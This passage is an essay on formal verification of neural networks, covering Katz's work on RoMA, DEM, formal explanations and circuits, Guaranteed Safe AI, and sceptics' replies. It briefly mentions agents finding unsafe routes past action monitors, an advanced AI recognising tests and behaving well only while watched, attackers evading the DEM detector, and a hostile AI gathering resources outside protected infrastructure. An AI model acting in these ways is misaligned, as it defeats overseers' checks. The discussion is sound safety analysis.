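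In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that keeps dividing the input range until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small synthetic networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact figures. For one network, it estimated that 90.36% of inputs were safe, and the true figure was 89.40%. On five ACAS Xu networks, RoMA took under 16 minutes and estimated that between 97.2% and 99.2% of inputs satisfied a property that Reluplex had found to be false on nearly every network. Exact Count had not finished after 24 hours, so there were no exact figures to compare with these estimates. RoMA usefully added an estimate of how often the property fails.

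An error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than one in a billion, and the six networks in the comparison failed on between 10% and 95% of inputs. To estimate a failure rate of one in a billion, RoMA would have to use its bell curve six standard deviations from the mean. The most extreme of a thousand samples is usually a little over three standard deviations away, and beyond that the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, with no data to check it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when the scores are not normally distributed, as happened with typing errors in language models. They also concede that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic fault. If the spike in the earlier example covered a millionth of the inputs, a thousand samples would have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Every sampled output would then be exactly zero, giving no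 sign of the spike.

The margin of error in gRoMA creates another difficulty. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the number of inputs needed for a margin *t* with a probability α of being wrong:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

With 99% confidence and a margin of one in a billion, *n* is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The formula does not account for how rare failures are, so it requires far more samples than the 4.6 billion above. Levy and Perl outline how a maker of automatic emergency brakes could use this method to certify them to one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements from an actual braking system.

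*DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) instead certifies individual answers while the network runs. During calibration, DEM takes images that the network classifies correctly, along with adversarial versions of them, and generates 1,000 random variations of each. It counts how many variations receive the same label as the image itself. The count tends to be high for genuine images and lower for adversarial ones, whose wrong label often applies to only a small range of similar images. For each category, DEM then picks the size of variation and the threshold that best separate the two groups. In use, it repeats the count for each new image, accepts the network's answer if the count is above the threshold and otherwise refers the image to a person.

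The researchers tested DEM on two networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, such as cats, frogs and aeroplanes. It caught between 86% and 99% of adversarial images, depending on the category and network, whereas an established detector caught between 30% and 57%. However, DEM also raised more false alarms. For frogs on one of the networks, it accepted 99% of genuine images and caught 99% of adversarial ones, but for cats it accepted only about half of the genuine images, so a person would have to check the rest.

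Katz and colleagues concluded that the overall results fall short of aerospace standards, but suggested that the best categories meet them. The test was far too small to show that any category does. The frog category had 452 adversarial images, and even if DEM had caught them all, the true miss rate could have been as high as one in 150.

Neither RoMA nor DEM limits the harm that a deliberate attacker can do. RoMA measures how often random changes cause an error, but if one change in a billion fools the network, an attacker can search for that one. Levy and Perl therefore exclude attacks from their certificate. DEM looks for adversarial inputs, but its developers tested it on a standard attack that was not designed to evade it. Someone who knew how DEM worked could look for an altered image whose neighbours mostly receive the same wrong label, and DEM would accept it. A proof of local robustness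 has a clear advantage here because it covers every change within the permitted distance.

### Driverless cars and breast screening

Companies and hospitals already use AI in safety-critical work without formal proofs. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and regulators mostly intervene afterwards, through recalls or, for driverless cars in California, by restricting permits. Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. By the company's own analysis of more than 100 million driverless miles, they have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If "safe" means causing fewer injuries than the drivers these cars replace, this is strong evidence against Katz's claim that safe deployment needs formal guarantees.

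Waymo's driving record provides much less evidence about rare failures. If the cars had driven 300 million miles at an average of 20 miles an hour, they would have been driving for 15 million hours. Even if a particular kind of accident had never happened in that time, Waymo could conclude only that it happens less than about once in five million hours, a limit 200 times looser than aviation's. The cars also run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake. Waymo issued a software recall in 2024 after a driverless car hit a utility pole, and another in December 2025 because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

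Good average performance had not ruled out these faults. A proof probably would not have either, because someone would first have had to define a stopped school bus in terms of what the car's sensors detect.

The evidence from medicine is better because it comes from a randomised trial. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, followed about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

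The trial measured radiologists and software together, so it does not show how the software would perform alone. It was also too small to rule out rare faults. If half the women were in the AI group, a fault affecting one in 18,000 women would have had about a 5% chance of never occurring in the trial. If it had occurred, the result might have looked like any other missed cancer.

Even so, requiring a proof first would also do harm, because screening without AI misses about a quarter of cancers. Airliners are different because their existing systems fail so rarely that a network could perform well for years and still be more dangerous than the system it replaced.

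## Whether the case extends to language models and general AI

"Do not turn towards the intruder" is easy to write as a formula because the network's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and its outputs are turns. "Recognise a pedestrian" is harder because the inputs are pixels, and an engineer would need a formula that picks out exactly the images with a pedestrian in them. Anyone who had that formula could use it instead of the network. "Do not deceive the user" is harder still. Whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what is true and what the reader already believes, and neither is an input or an output of the network.

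### The missing specification

Katz told his summer-school audience in 2018 that choosing properties needs human input. He was also co-investigator on a project, led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya of Heriot-Watt University, on what Imperial College London calls "the problem of the missing spec". It aimed to find and formalise more kinds of property for autonomous systems. The only listed publication with Katz's name on it is a case study of robustness, which was already the most familiar property in the field.

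Proving robustness doesn't require defining a pedestrian, because the proof only has to show that small changes to a given picture don't change its label. But the guarantee covers only pictures nearly identical to ones people have already labelled.

Katz, Komendantskaya and nine colleagues returned to the subject in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The inputs a network receives in use are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and in most cases nobody can define that part mathematically. Engineers approximate it with small regions around the training examples, of which there may be hundreds of millions. Queries to the verifier can also misrepresent simple facts. If a system encodes "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1, the usual query allows any value in between, so a counterexample may depend on a meaningless input such as 0.97.

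The standard query language adds to the difficulty. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in it, and a query can refer to only one network. The paper describes newer languages, such as Vehicle, in which engineers state a property in terms of the original problem and a compiler translates it. These languages make it easier to specify properties that engineers can already define, such as a stopping distance, but they don't help engineers define honesty.

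### What Katz has measured in language models

Levy and colleagues, who include Katz, call exact verification impractical for modern language models. The models have billions of parameters, and verifiers need weights that companies often keep secret. The team therefore estimated robustness with RoMA, their sampling method.

They tested two training snapshots of BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. BERT is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots and has fewer parameters than the largest image classifier in the verification competition. Both snapshots classify sentences as positive or negative, and neither generates text.

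In one test, the researchers replaced words with similar ones, making up to 1,000 variants of each of 1,821 sentences. The judgement stayed correct in 97.18% of variants for the better snapshot and 96.60% for the other. RoMA relies on the scores following a bell curve, but they did so for only 82% and 75% of the sentences, respectively. The replacement words came from Word2Vec, which places words close together when they occur in similar contexts. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often do, so some replacements may have changed a sentence's meaning, in which case the model was right to change its answer. The test needed a formal definition of having the same meaning, which doesn't exist.

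The other test used typing errors. RoMA's estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, but they came with no guarantee because the scores did not follow a bell curve. The researchers then tried every single-letter replacement and got exact figures of 94.61% and 93.84%. They could do this without a proof or sampling because a sentence of 100 letters has only 2,500 such variants. With two errors it has about three million, and with five errors it has more than 700 trillion.

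These are useful measurements of a very narrow property. A model that helps someone build a weapon could still score 100% on both tests if it helps regardless of how they spell the request.

Some rules for language models are easier to formalise because they concern actions rather than meanings. For example, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might have to log in before it reads any data, and a program outside the model can enforce that. Katz's override rules of 2020 worked similarly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of such methods. On one benchmark, language models translated English into a formal planning language correctly only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. In another study, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because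 they found other unsafe routes. A rule about single actions may therefore not make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty, since each rests on one or two studies.

### Proving why a network answered

The formal explanations in Katz's 2026 keynote partly get around the missing specification. A formal explanation is a set of input features that, as long as their values stay fixed, guarantees the network's answer however the other features change. An engineer can compute one without defining "pedestrian", then look at the result and notice that the answer "pedestrian" depends on a patch of pavement.

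To find an explanation, the program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether any values of the free features could change the answer. If they could, the program fixes the latest feature again.

Suppose a network approves a loan for anyone who owns a house, or who has both a job and savings, and an applicant has all three. The program frees the house first, and the house stays free because the job and savings still guarantee approval. Freeing either the job or the savings as well would allow a rejection, so both stay fixed. The explanation is "job and savings". Neither part can be removed, but this is not the smallest explanation, because the house alone would have been enough. The program would have found that smaller explanation if it had started with the job.

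To find the smallest set, the program instead searches for groups of features that can change the answer when freed together. Here, one group is house and job, and the other is house and savings. Every explanation must fix at least one feature from each group, and the smallest set that does so contains only the house.

Freeing features one by one takes one verifier call per feature, or 784 calls for a 28-by-28-pixel image. According to the abstract published by CAV, Katz's talk covered three ways to reduce the work: building up explanations step by step for robots that make many decisions in a row, starting from a simplified network, and freeing many features at once. Even when it takes less work to compute, an explanation covers only one answer to one input. It can also be larger than it needs to be, because the free features may take combinations of values that never occur in practice.

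In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied the same idea to the inside of the network. They looked for circuits, parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole while everything else stays at a fixed value such as zero. Researchers usually check a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan instead used a verifier to prove that the circuit's output stayed within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a small region. They then removed parts one at a time for as long as the proof succeeded.

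This search can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary. In a network that computes ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*, removing either ReLU changes the output for positive *x*, but removing both changes nothing. A search that removes one part at a time therefore keeps all three, although *x* alone gives the same output. The authors proved that this cannot happen under a stricter test, which also varies the values outside the circuit over a suitable range.

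They tried the method on four image networks. One reads handwritten digits and has 31 neurons. The others have 8, 48 and 72 filters, which are small pattern detectors, and the one with 8 helps an aircraft to taxi. Circuits that researchers had checked only on samples stayed faithful across the whole region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. This is good evidence for Katz's general point about testing, since most of these circuits matched the network on the samples but failed somewhere close by. The proved circuits were always faithful, because the method guarantees it, and were only slightly larger. Each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, whereas sampling took less than a second.

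For the digit network, that comes to about 20 seconds per neuron. BERT has roughly 37,000 neurons in its main processing layers, so at the same speed one pass would take eight or nine days, which is tolerable. But each call would have to prove something about all of BERT, which is over a thousand times larger than the vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition. A proved circuit in a language model would also show only which parts produce an answer, and someone would still have to decide whether those parts amount to deception.

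### Guaranteed Safe AI

Katz proves properties of a network's outputs, but people who worry about general AI mostly worry about the effects of those outputs on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) tried to extend proof to those effects. Katz is not one of the paper's 17 authors, but they include Clark Barrett, who developed Reluplex with him, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

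Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For ACAS Xu, a world model would contain equations for how both aircraft move and a range of possible pilot reactions. Engineers could then try to prove that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other, instead of proving only that the network gives sensible advice. Researchers already attempt such proofs for small controllers and hold a yearly competition for them.

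A verifier could approve or refuse each action an opaque AI system proposes without examining its weights. This removes the obstacle that led Levy and colleagues to use sampling, which was the system's size, but it shifts the difficulty to the specification and the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, because almost any fact may decide whether advice turns out to be harmful. Proving instead that it never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, which "completely encodes all things that humans might want". Katz's ACAS Xu properties fit their description of level 3, hand-written rules for limited properties.

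They also have reason to distrust tests because an advanced system might recognise one and behave well only while it lasts. Katz's case doesn't need this argument, and nobody suspects a collision-avoidance network of behaving this way.

A proof relative to a world model is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability of at least

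$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error of one in 10,000 per step, the guarantee falls to 37% after 10,000 steps. A system that acts once a second would need an error below about three in ten trillion per step to meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Nobody could confirm an error that small by observation, for the same reason that nobody can fly three billion test hours. So at the strictest safety levels, the proof does not get rid of the measurement problem.

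Modellers can rely less on exact predictions by allowing for a wider range of behaviour than they expect. For example, they might let another driver do anything between braking hard and accelerating fully, and require a proof that covers the whole range. This approach has limits, because a car that had to be safe whatever anyone else did could not drive at all.

Work in this direction has continued, mostly as research agendas. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models that verifiers can analyse. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, one proponent described how researchers extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network and proved that it adds any numbers correctly. Addition is a convenient example,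 though, because everyone agrees on the right answer. The speaker also wants the law to ban general AI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans drugs that lack them.

### The sceptics' reply

Andrew Dickson made the case against in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His best example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults inside the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave the other 80%.

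Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are too complicated to model any time soon. To prove a new virus harmless, he says, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body of 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. He adds that a proof about a machine does not show that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Someone using a chatbot over the internet, for example, cannot tell which model is running.

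A software-testing specialist similarly argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. The formula above supports this argument.

The virus example is less convincing. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. One of Dickson's readers pointed out that this is a much narrower task. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a human body. The list will miss a pathogen nobody has thought of, but the property is precise and worth having.

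Steve Omohundro, one of the 17 authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post. He accepted most of the specific points but said that engineers should design systems to be verifiable rather than try to verify existing ones. Designing for verification is also the best answer to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), which argues that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable case, however much computing power it has. A safe system can refuse any action that its verifier fails to prove safe. It will then refuse some acceptable actions too, and how many depends on the design.

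Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs easier to produce, and it has. *Counting by the Book* (2026), a verification of Alaska's ranked-choice elections, used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to help write its proofs. A small program checked every step, so nobody had to trust the models. But people decided what to formalise, and they wrote or reviewed all the major definitions. Dickson had predicted much the same, granting that AI would help with proving but doubting that it would soon help with modelling and specification.

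Another commenter argued that programmers can prove their software resists attack, because that property concerns their own code. Proving that it will never harm anything else would require a model of everything it might touch, including undiscovered bugs in other people's databases. Omohundro's goal is closer to proving that software resists attack. He told a different reader that he was "focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks". He wants verified software, cryptography and hardware, including hard limits on the computing power available to AI. This is a much more modest aim than proving that a general AI will behave well, and most of Dickson's objections don't apply to it. Omohundro acknowledged that a hostile system might still hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure.

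### Where Katz fits

Katz's case concerns components, so he can agree with much of what each side says. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, he holds that tests alone cannot give enough assurance where lives are at stake, and he wants proofs that an independent program can check. But he has also co-written papers that accept two of the sceptics' main points, that exact verification is impractical for large language models and that real-world inputs usually lack a mathematical definition. Dickson supports verifying software against internal faults, especially once AI helps to run power stations and water treatment plants. He could accept Katz's weaker claim, that a proof gives more assurance about a stated property than tests do, without changing his mind about general AI.

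The stronger claim in Katz's grant text, that the lack of formal guarantees prevents safe deployment in critical systems, has larger consequences for language models than for aviation. Engineers can at least write down the properties a collision-avoidance network should have and start proving them, but nobody can yet state most of the properties that matter for a general-purpose language model in a hospital or a power station. Taken literally, the claim would rule out every such use of language models for now, though Katz does not draw that conclusion in the grant text.

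Katz does not discuss loss of control, human extinction or a pause in AI development in the 2018 lecture, the grant text, his 2025 remarks on generative AI or the keynote abstract. His arguments about components don't commit him to a position on any of these topics. Someone could want a proof that an aircraft turns the right way whether they think advanced AI could escape human control or find the idea absurd.
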